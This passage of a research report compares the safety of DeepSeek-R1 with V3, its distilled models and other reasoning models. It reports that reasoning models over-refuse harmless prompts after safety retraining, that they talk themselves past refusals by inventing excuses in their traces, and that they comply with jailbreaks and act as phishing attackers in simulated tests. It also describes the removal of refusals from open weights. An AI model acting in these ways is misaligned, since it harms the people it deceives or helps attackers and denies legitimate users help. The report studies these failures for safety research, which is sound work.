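| HarmBench: unsafe | 33.0% | 65.0% |
| 50 languages: safety score | 75.3% | 74.2% |

Comparing R1 with V3 rules out filters, model size and the base model's data as causes of the difference. On plain questions, R1 gave about 85 more unsafe answers than V3 out of 1,120, too many to attribute to chance. Nearly all of the difference was in questions about illegal activities and harm to people, and R1 did no worse than V3 on questions about discrimination.

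Refusals account for little of V3's advantage over R1 under jailbreaks. V3's refusal rate on these prompts was 7 percentage points higher, and the other 42.5 points came from answers that engaged with the question and that the judge considered safe. R1 lost mostly the ability to answer carefully when a template contained instructions to do otherwise.

DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 83.3% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions about format, compared with 86.1% for V3. These results don't support the idea that R1 is easier to jailbreak because it is better at following instructions, including those in a jailbreak.

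V3's lead on plain questions was also much smaller in other languages. Under the scoring DeepSeek used for its language test, V3 would score about 80.8% on the original Chinese and English questions and R1 about 73.7%. Across 50 languages, the two were about one percentage point apart. R1's caution seems to have carried over well from Chinese and English, unlike V3's, possibly because R1 sometimes reasons in English when the user writes in another language and so may apply what it learned from English safety examples.

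The comparison does not show which part of R1's later training was responsible. R1 and V3 differed in their reasoning samples, reinforcement learning and helpfulness rewards, and probably in how much safety training they had, though DeepSeek does not say how long V3's lasted. The kind of safety data may have differed less, because DeepSeek built R1's reward data on V3's, with "a similar distribution of preference pairs and training prompts".

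R1's reasoning trace also gave the judge more text that could contain something harmful. On HarmBench, R1's unsafe rate fell from 65.0% to 42.0% when DeepSeek hid the trace, which reduced the gap with V3 from 32 points to 9. DeepSeek did not publish results with the trace hidden for the jailbreak templates, so part of the 49.5-point gap there may also come from the trace.

In other tests, R1 was safer than V3 in some respects and less safe in others. Zhou and colleagues found R1 12.8 points safer on AIR-Bench, which covers the widest range of subjects, but far less safe when asked to run malicious code. In the part of the malicious-code test about deceiving people, R1 scored more than 50 points below V3. If R1 had become generally worse at recognizing harm, the AIR-Bench result would be hard to explain.

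### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

DeepSeek did not train R1 from the finished V3, so V3's results do not show how R1 behaved before its reasoning training. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model allows a before-and-after comparison because DeepSeek started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which could already refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek fine-tuned it for two to three passes over the samples from R1's third stage. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the distilled models, so this one had no safety rewards from DeepSeek.

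Zhou and colleagues found the distilled model less safe than the original Llama model. Its safety rate was 46.0% on AIR-Bench, compared with 52.9% for Llama, and 43.2% on the malicious code test, compared with 70.4%. These differences, about 390 of 5,694 prompts and 136 of 500 tasks, are far larger than chance would produce. The distilled model also did worse on cyberattack requests, 22.3% compared with 27.1%, but that difference is only 18 of 377 requests and could be due to chance.

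Fine-tuning can erode refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. It adjusts a model's weights to make the training answers more likely, and preserves other behaviour only to the extent that the data include examples of it. In most of DeepSeek's samples, the model works through a user's problem until it is solved. Llama normally refuses in its first few words, but after hundreds of thousands of examples that open by working through the request, an immediate refusal becomes less likely. The distilled model can still refuse after thinking, but the training data gave it few examples of doing so.

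Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar loss of safety after other kinds of supervised fine-tuning, so the effect isn't specific to reasoning. Showing that reasoning data are especially harmful would require fine-tuning a second copy of Llama on the same amount of ordinary chat data and comparing the two models. The effect also varied by category. The distilled model was more than 20 points less safe than Llama in AIR-Bench categories such as security risks, but 11 points safer on hateful and toxic content.

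DeepSeek built the other five distilled models from models without an "Instruct" label, so they had few refusals to lose. Yet *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that they fully refused between 24.5% and 35.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Some of this refusing may have come from AI-written answers on the web pages used to train the original models. More probably, the general samples contained some refusals, but too few to make refusing reliable.

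### Retraining the distilled models to refuse

If R1 and its distilled versions simply lack safety training, adding some should help without making them much worse at reasoning. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, working mainly at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, tested this on the five smaller distilled models. They gave harmful prompts to the full R1 and told it to look for risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if the risks were obvious. They kept only the refusals, which gave them 15,000 examples, 10,000 for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned each distilled model on this set once.

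They had first considered giving R1 written safety policies, as in deliberative alignment, but R1 sometimes reasoned around the policies by placing a harmful request in a less restricted category. They therefore chose only clearly unacceptable requests and told R1 to refuse them.

The retrained 32-billion-parameter model did much better on StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 for no useful help to 1 for full compliance:

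| StrongREJECT condition | Distilled R1 32B | After retraining | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Persuasion by misrepresentation | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

The gains therefore held up fairly well under persuasive rewording but less well under a deliberate search. The training set included jailbreaks, so these results don't test how well training on plain requests alone would carry over to them. On real harmful prompts from users of another chatbot, the full refusal rate rose only from 49.6% to 67.8%, and the model still fully complied with 31.8% of the prompts.

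The loss of reasoning ability was small. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 95.9% to 95.7% on 500 mathematics problems and from 73.6% to 70.1%, or about one problem, on a 30-problem competition. Its score on difficult science questions did not change, and its programming score fell by 0.6 points. Its average score fell by about one point if we exclude a test of truthfulness, on which it gained 7.6 points. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues include that test and report a slight rise in the average.

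The greater cost was in refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often each model fully refused XSTest's prompts.

| Model size | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
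| 32B | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call this "a slight increase", which greatly understates the change in the smaller models. After retraining, the 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly nine in ten harmless prompts. The gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts shrank from 27 percentage points to 9, so it had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked alarming. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the same gap grew from 22 points to 62, so retraining did make it better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones. The training set contained only requests that the models should refuse, and adding harmless requests with alarming wording might have reduced the unnecessary refusals.

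Other teams have built similar training sets. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), SafeChain and STAR-1 follow deliberative alignment in pairing harmful prompts with detailed reasoning and clear refusals. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 improved safety by an average of 40% on four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by an average of 1.1% on five tasks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found their own 8-billion-parameter model safer than SafeChain's. The survey also reports an experiment in which short, simple reasoning gave about as much safety as longer reasoning, so the retraining data may not need traces as long as R1's.

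Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a model's earlier behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on reasoning based on safety policies, written by distilled R1 models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not always produce safer students. The quality of the teacher's reasoning also affected the student's general ability, which fell by about half in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from the smallest distilled R1.

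The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe.

To find where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each retrained model with its original version. At each token of an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and the researchers averaged it over the L tokens of the prompt and answer:

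average divergence = (1/L) × Σ KL(retrained model ‖ original model)

The retrained model's average divergence from its original version was lower on unsafe answers. The pattern was clearer in the models' internal activity. The researchers then chose, from eight answers, the one whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. This reduced attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the same method reduced them by an average of 22% to 48%.

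Pathmanathan and Huang concluded that the unsafe answers are left over from the original model. Their results also fit another explanation, because retraining teaches a distinctive style of reasoning about policies, and any answer without that style will look more like the original, whatever its cause. Under either explanation, the inconsistency across repeated samples shows that safety retraining can leave a model sometimes answering requests it appears to have learned to refuse. The method also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

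### Damaged refusals or light safety training?

Zhou and colleagues suggested that the gap comes from too little safety training for R1 and from the loss of existing refusals for the distilled Llama. The evidence supports this distinction. Llama already refused some requests before distillation, and it refused fewer afterward. R1 started from a base model with no assistant training, so it cannot have lost V3's refusals. However, it could have learned some refusals in the third stage and lost them during the 1,300 steps of the fourth stage that had no safety rewards. Safety scores for DeepSeek's intermediate versions would show whether this happened.

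For plain requests, light safety training is the more convincing explanation. DeepSeek gave R1 few training steps with safety rewards, and R1 could refuse clearly when told to look for risks. In the distilled models, one training pass over 15,000 examples brought the score for plain StrongREJECT requests to zero and reduced the larger models' reasoning ability very little. If reasoning and refusal seriously conflicted, the loss should have been greater. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model the same size as the 32B distilled model, scored 0.04 on the same requests without the researchers retraining it.

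Jailbreak results are harder to explain this way. V3 had similar safety data and was far more robust than R1. QwQ-32B refused plain requests well but was as easy to jailbreak as the distilled R1, so its safety training had not carried over to disguised requests. Reasoning training probably contributed, because it taught R1 to write long reasoning that could lead it to comply, and V3's kind of safety training had not prepared it for that. If so, reasoning models need more safety training than ordinary chat models, and a different kind. Securing them would still be possible, since Astra, also a reasoning model, refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cyberattack jailbreaks.

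## What does the visible reasoning change?

A chat model without a reasoning trace has to start its reply with either a refusal or an answer. R1 writes its trace first, and can move toward or away from a refusal at any point in it.

### Safety thinking

Zhou and colleagues read R1's outputs and found that it usually refused only after considering in its trace whether the request was safe, a step they call safety thinking. R1 refused if it judged the request unsafe, and answered if it judged the request acceptable or never considered its safety. Models without a trace usually refused at once.

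Suppose a student asks for a fake doctor's note to get out of an exam. The model's reasoning trace might begin, "No doctor wrote this, so it would be forgery. I should decline and explain how to ask for a later date." Or it might begin, "A doctor's note needs a letterhead, a date and a reason for the absence," and end with a finished note. The model might correctly call the request dishonest if asked, but it raises the issue on its own only in the first trace.

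In the phishing test, R1 showed no safety thinking at the start of the conversations. OpenAI's o3-mini almost always declined at the start, and in some of the few conversations where it did attack, it later recognised the risk and stopped.

R1 can also consider safety in its reasoning and still comply with a harmful request. In some jailbreak traces, R1 never mentioned a risk. In others, it noted the danger but continued with the request, or took the disguised request to be harmless. Training R1 to consider safety more often would help only when it never raises the risk. To avoid the other failures, it would need to act on the dangers it notes and get better at recognising disguised requests.

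Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each failure occurred. Their observation also does not prove that safety thinking causes refusals, because a model that was going to refuse anyway might write a cautious trace first.

### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

Zhou and colleagues also graded the traces and final answers separately, with the same judge and instructions. The table shows the share of each that the judge rated safe.

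| Test | R1, answer | R1, trace | R1 70B (distilled), answer | R1 70B (distilled), trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Cyberattack requests | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Running malicious code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The reasoning traces were less safe than the final answers in every test, by 2 to 14 percentage points. In the more serious cases, the trace set out usable methods before the model identified the problem and refused. In milder cases, the model identified the risk early and mentioned some general information while looking for a safer way to help.

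*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in tests of R1 and its six distilled versions. On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, 22.4% of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, and only 1.7% combined a safe trace with an unsafe answer. About 61% of unsafe traces led to unsafe answers, compared with 4% of safe traces. On a set of jailbreaks, the rates were 82% and 12%. A jailbreak can therefore produce an unsafe answer even when the judge rates the trace as safe.

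Researchers were still finding unsafe reasoning behind safe answers in 2026. In one case from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a model's final answer advised against physically confronting a neighbour, but its trace had explored an unsafe strategy. After training aimed at the reasoning, the trace for the same prompt considered non-violent alternatives.

These rates are less certain than rates for final answers, because traces are harder to judge. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on the prompts, traces and answers of four reasoning models, and found traces substantially harder to classify than prompts or answers. A long trace may mention a danger in order to reject it, and a judge can mistake this for helping with the request. Anyone who self-hosts R1 and uses a guard model to check its traces faces the same difficulty.

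### Which HarmBench score to compare

In DeepSeek's HarmBench test without the company's filter, counting R1's reasoning trace along with its final answer lowered its safety score from 58.0% to 35.0%. This widened R1's gap with GPT-4o, which has no separate trace, from 14.7 to 37.7 percentage points, and its gap with o1 from 26 to 49 points.

Nobody outside OpenAI could grade o1's trace in the same way, so Jiang and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study. If o1 also wrote harmful material before refusing, neither its users nor DeepSeek's judge would have seen it. The 58.0% is therefore the fairer score for comparing final answers, though OpenAI's filters may still have helped o1.

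The 35.0% figure better describes what a user gets from a self-hosted copy. Someone who runs R1 can read the whole trace, including any instructions that came before a final refusal. Developers who serve a model through an API can hide or shorten the trace, although not all do. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 was also accessible.

The trace may have a larger effect on HarmBench than it usually does. On the other five public benchmarks in *DeepSeek-R1*, hiding the trace changed R1's score by at most about one point. On Do-Not-Answer, the score fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Removing text cannot make a response more harmful, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

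### How useful the harmful answers are

A vague answer and a detailed plan count as the same failure in a refusal rate, so Zhou and colleagues also used two reward models to score how helpful the unsafe answers were. They compared R1 with V3, and the 70-billion-parameter distilled model with Llama 3.3. To keep differences in refusal rates from affecting the result, they used only the AIR-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely.

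Both reasoning models generally received higher helpfulness scores than their counterparts, and their answers were usually more detailed and better organised. But the scores came from a reward model, which estimates how helpful an answer looks without testing whether the instructions would work. It may score a long, tidy answer higher even if it contains mistakes.

The phishing test measured skill more directly, though still in a simulation. Llama 3.3 graded each attacking model from 0 to 5 on persuasion, rapport-building and argument.

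| Model | Persuasion | Rapport | Argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3.78 | 1.86 | 3.03 | 2.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.58 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| R1 70B (distilled) | 2.31 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.61 |

Each reasoning model did better than the model it was paired with, and R1's largest advantage over V3 was in persuasion. V3 still did better than the distilled reasoning model, so general ability matters as well as reasoning. Since R1 and V3 attacked in all 200 conversations, comparing only their refusals would have shown no difference between them. o3-mini attacked too rarely for the scores to show whether R1's attacks were more skilled.

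### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Training on harmless problems can teach a model to reason its way past its own refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, including distilled R1 models, on 313 plain harmful requests. Before reasoning training, fewer than 5% of answers counted as harmful. After training on subjects such as mathematics and code, the rates were between 60% and 95%. They graded only the final answers, so the reasoning traces did not inflate these rates. However, they set a low threshold for counting an answer as harmful, at level 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

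In many failures, the model wrote an excuse in its trace that the user had never given. For the fake doctor's note, it might write, "Perhaps this is a prop for a school play," and then produce the note. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in about 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also noted in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly labelled 95% to 99% unsafe.

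To test whether the excuses affected the outcome, Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of s1.1-7B, a small Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning problems. They identified one pattern associated with complying and another with perceiving a request as harmful. Across 102 examples, an excuse raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, the compliance measure changed by only −0.2 and the harmfulness measure by 0.1. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern after an excuse made refusals more common again.

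Yong and Bach searched the model's training problems for common phrases from these excuses, such as "maybe the user", and found none, so the model had not simply copied them. They suggest that reasoning training made the model more likely to comply in general, and that the excuses then made it perceive requests as less harmful.

This account fits the distilled Llama model better than the full R1, because only Llama could refuse before its reasoning training. R1 did sometimes note a danger and help anyway, but nobody has run the sentence-replacement experiment on it.

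### Where in the trace a refusal fails

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* that the failure occurs at the end of the trace. They trained a probe on internal activity to estimate at each token how likely a model was to refuse. In poorly performing models, including two distilled R1 models, the estimate stayed high through most of the trace and dropped sharply in the last few tokens. Models that refused more reliably, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. Switching off a small share of the components that carry information between tokens brought attack success rates below 10%, so those components helped cause the failures.

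However, the probe may have learned to detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The high estimates would then show that the models recognised the harm, as Yong and Bach also found.

Another experiment found that the beginning of the trace could determine whether the model refused. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open-weight models. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. In all four models, answers from the same trace varied less than answers from different traces, so the trace influenced refusal.

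The team then looked at 32 prompts for which one trace led to refusal and another to compliance. In the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, the trace's first sentence often determined whether the model refused or complied. One opening could consistently lead to refusal while another with almost the same meaning consistently led to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from R1.

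*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that these models deliberate about safety. The study tested four open-weight reasoning models, none from DeepSeek. A probe of the model's internal activity at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an accuracy of 76% to 88% when refusals and compliance were weighted equally. Predictions based on the first word itself were much less accurate.

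Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and generated eight answers from each remaining part. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measured disagreement as:

4q(1 − q)

The result is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. With only the first fifth of the trace fixed, the models averaged less than 0.2, so the rest of the trace rarely changed the outcome.

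Some traces appeared to change direction, for instance from caution to compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always shifted it in the direction the text suggested.

Ri's and Yamaguchi's results are compatible if most requests have a likely outcome from the start and the trace decides the outcome for only a minority. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcomes were uncertain for their sentence-by-sentence test. A probe's success also shows only that the outcome is predictable, but the trace may still be needed to produce it.

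Thinking seems to matter more in the distilled R1 models than in Ri's four models. When Jiang and colleagues made the 70-billion-parameter model skip its reasoning, the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT's requests rose from 55.3% to 99.7%. For the smallest distilled model, it rose from 19.2% to 95.2%. The improvement cannot come only from removing reasoning text that a judge might flag, since 36.5% of the R1 family's final answers to these requests were also unsafe. The distilled models evidently could refuse, and their long reasoning often led them to answer instead. Skipping it, however, gives up the main reason for using these models.

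### Reasoning in models trained to refuse

Ri and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often, while the other three models complied more often. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train this open-weight model to reason about safety rules. It complied with 26.5% of a difficult set of harmful prompts, compared with 47.3% to 86.9% for the others. In the uncertain cases that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, its decision formed gradually over the reasoning trace instead of depending on the opening sentence.

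GPT-OSS-20B also refused 44.9% of Ri's harmless prompts, and reasoning increased those refusals too. Reasoning seems to have strengthened this model's tendency to refuse in general more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. None of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones by reasoning.

Even R1's reasoning sometimes helps. In Zhou and colleagues' test of 810 jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 73.9% for R1 and 84.6% for V3. They saw cases in which R1's reasoning identified the hazard and its answer was relatively safe. But DeepSeek's jailbreak templates succeeded much more often against R1 than against V3, so whether R1's reasoning helps may depend on how the request is disguised. The size of R1's lead in Zhou and colleagues' test is also uncertain, because the 73.9% implies that 26.1% of R1's answers were safe, while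 the study's comparison of traces and answers gives 33.2%.

Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. When Jiang and colleagues forced the 70-billion-parameter distilled model to keep thinking, its rate of safe responses to StrongREJECT rose from 55.3% to 86.9%. They suggest the extra length gave it more chance to reconsider. On jailbreaks the rate rose only from 67.2% to 73.6%, and Ri and colleagues found that extra thinking did not change the outcome in their models.

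A small amount of safety training can prevent many of the failures. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning from the STAR-1 dataset to s1.1-7B's 1,000 training problems. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its mathematics and science scores. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but the model no longer acted on it.

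Yong and Bach's main tests did not include harmless requests, but Ri and colleagues found that safety training can make a model refuse many of these too. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the full STAR-1 dataset, its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. Training GPT-OSS-20B on the same data instead raised its compliance with harmful prompts, from 26.5% to 71.7%. Learning to imitate another model's safety reasoning may have displaced the reasoning that OpenAI had trained into it.

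## Did the developers plan for different threats?

DeepSeek advises anyone who runs R1 as a service to add a filter. Anthropic and OpenAI tie their strictest safeguards to particular dangers, chiefly help with biological weapons. If DeepSeek expected a filter to stop harmful answers, it had less reason to train R1 to refuse, which could explain part of the gap. But even without a filter, R1 avoids most direct questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, so DeepSeek evidently built some kinds of refusal into the model itself.

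### DeepSeek's advice to other developers

The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that open release brings "potential risks of misuse". It twice recommends a filter for companies that serve the model to other people, but recommends nothing for private copies.

DeepSeek's published tests focus on harmful content, and its in-house questions give cybercrime no more weight than family ethics. None of the tests measures whether R1 could help a beginner cause serious harm they could not cause without it. DeepSeek may have studied this privately. According to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025), the company had already evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the most serious kind, but the safety report contains no results from those evaluations.

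The advice also came late, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek planned before the release. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, collected the comparison scores for its safety report in April, and discussed the risks in *Nature* in September. By then Cisco and others had publicised R1's weaknesses.

A host can in turn leave safety testing to the customer. When Microsoft announced that it would host R1, it said it had tested the model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for US restrictions on Chinese models, reports that by August 2026 Microsoft's documentation stated that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and left safety evaluation to the customer. The article counts Chinese open-weight models in that group. A customer who assumes that DeepSeek or the host has done the evaluation may deploy a model that nobody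 has tested for its intended use.

### Biological weapons and the American frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This means a beginner could use it to create a known biological threat they could not have created otherwise. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having reached that level.

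Anthropic made a similar commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to hold back certain models until it had safety measures able to contain them, according to *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*. The policy's first real test was Claude Opus 4, which was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Hvylya, citing a TIME investigation, reports that Anthropic had also delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days while staff studied worrying results from a biological weapons test.

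Both companies also plan for the theft of their weights, since a thief could run the model without the company's filters. Anyone has been able to run R1 without such filters since its release.

These frameworks probably explain little of the gap on everyday harmful requests. A researcher who had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities wrote in Lawfare that Western companies had judged their previous leading models too weak to cause extreme harm. If that applied to o1, its refusals to write phishing emails came from OpenAI's ordinary content rules rather than a biological weapons threshold. Anthropic's classifiers are similarly narrow, because the company built and tested them mainly against questions about dangerous weapons.

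A company can also identify a danger and still release a model that sometimes contributes to it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where they operated a computer. This included knowingly giving small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

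### Amodei's remarks about DeepSeek

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons in a *ChinaTalk* interview (Schneider, 2025), which Lawfare carried on 5 February. Anthropic routinely tests whether models will produce information relevant to such weapons. Amodei called DeepSeek's performance "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and said the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating the information (quoted in TMTPost, *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test*, 2025).

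According to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*, he did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or give technical details, and neither company answered TechCrunch's questions. Without knowing the prompts, the scores and how Anthropic accessed the model, nobody else can check the ranking or tell whether a filter was active.

Other tests partly support the claim. In *Thoughtology*, R1 gave harmful answers to nearly half of HarmBench's plain requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. That is a poor result, but well short of having no blocks at all. Anthropic's questions may have been narrower or more technical, and R1 may have failed to recognise them as dangerous. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and supports strict controls on chip exports to China, so his description deserves less weight than a published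 test.

Amodei's quoted remarks concern DeepSeek's willingness to answer. The danger also depends on how much practical help its answers gave, which the remarks do not establish. A model with no blocks adds little risk if its answers contain only what a beginner could easily find elsewhere.

### Is it worth training open weights to refuse?

DeepSeek might have put little effort into refusals because anyone can remove them from published weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* and Wallace and colleagues describe how outside groups have removed refusals from open-weight models, including R1's political refusals, with little loss of ability. Altered copies of many models are available to download. Refusal training costs the developer money and can make a model decline harmless requests. On this argument, the developer accepts both drawbacks without stopping the people most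 determined to cause harm.

The usual reply is that most people run a model without altering it. Someone who wants to harass a former partner may give up after a refusal, or may never learn that altered copies exist. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about political refusals. It draws on political scientist Margaret Roberts's finding that Chinese censorship works partly through "friction", in which small obstacles deter many people even though determined users can get around them.

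Suppose 1,000 people each make one plain harmful request, and 50 of them use an altered copy of the model that answers everything. If the official model answers 30% of such requests, 335 people get help: 285 from the official model and 50 from the altered copy. Better training that cuts the official model's rate to 5% reduces the total to about 98, which prevents most of the misuse but doesn't stop any of the 50 people using the altered copy.

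Whether that is a success depends on the type of harm. For harassment or simple fraud, the number of people who get help matters a lot. For a biological weapon, one of the 50 could do more damage than everyone else combined. The example also assumes that few people use altered copies, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues measured how many do. Having to remove a model's refusals is a less lasting obstacle than having to jailbreak it, because one skilled person can publish an altered model for everyone else to use.

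### OpenAI's test of GPT-OSS without its refusals

OpenAI trained its open-weight GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, to refuse harmful requests, but it assumed that attackers would remove the refusals when it assessed worst-case risks. Wallace and colleagues argued that the safety tests for earlier open-weight releases had a gap because developers measured how often the released model refused, although a determined attacker would use a modified one.

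The developers of the 120-billion-parameter model imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. To estimate what that attacker could achieve, they made private copies of the model. One copy no longer refused unsafe requests, and they trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

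In biology, the strongest copy scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test except one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified GPT-OSS scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original GPT-OSS never refused any of these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help an attacker. Every model, including o3, failed on all the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The models were limited by their skill at long technical tasks, and often mismanaged their time or gave up on promising approaches.

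OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results in its release decision. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as GPT-OSS, or nearly so.

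Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. This makes the rivals look weaker than they could be, and so probably overstates the extra danger from GPT-OSS. The study could also understate the danger, because its specialist training data were limited and a better-equipped attacker could improve on its fairly simple software tools.

The developers acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with existing models. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to matter. They recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. Their conclusion applies only to a 2025 model, since a more capable one could be dangerous with the same changes.

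OpenAI therefore treated refusals as worth having in ordinary use but did not rely on them in the worst case. DeepSeek has not published such a worst-case test of R1.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

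Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before opening such a service to the public, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this process. Providers must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Article 21 applies the penalties in China's existing cybersecurity and data laws to violations.

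CAC teams audited models with a focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute quoted by Pan and Xu. Presumably, either an approved answer or a refusal could satisfy such an audit. During an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material.

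It is less clear whether the rules apply to weights that a company publishes for others to run. Pan and Xu write that all Chinese language models need government approval before release, but the Article 17 duties they describe apply to services for the public. DeepSeek published R1's weights and ran a public service at the same time. Under the rules, providers are expected to retrain models that produce illegal content, so a company may restrict its model to make its service compliant and then publish the same weights.

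Chinese officials have since discussed the risks of open release directly. In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, a technical standards body associated with the CAC updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to tech360.tv, the new version warned that flaws in an open model could spread to the applications built on it and would be harder to repair. It added that open release would help criminals train "malicious models", a threat close to the one OpenAI had tested with GPT-OSS. tech360.tv's account does not describe a ban on open release.

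### Political answers in the downloaded weights

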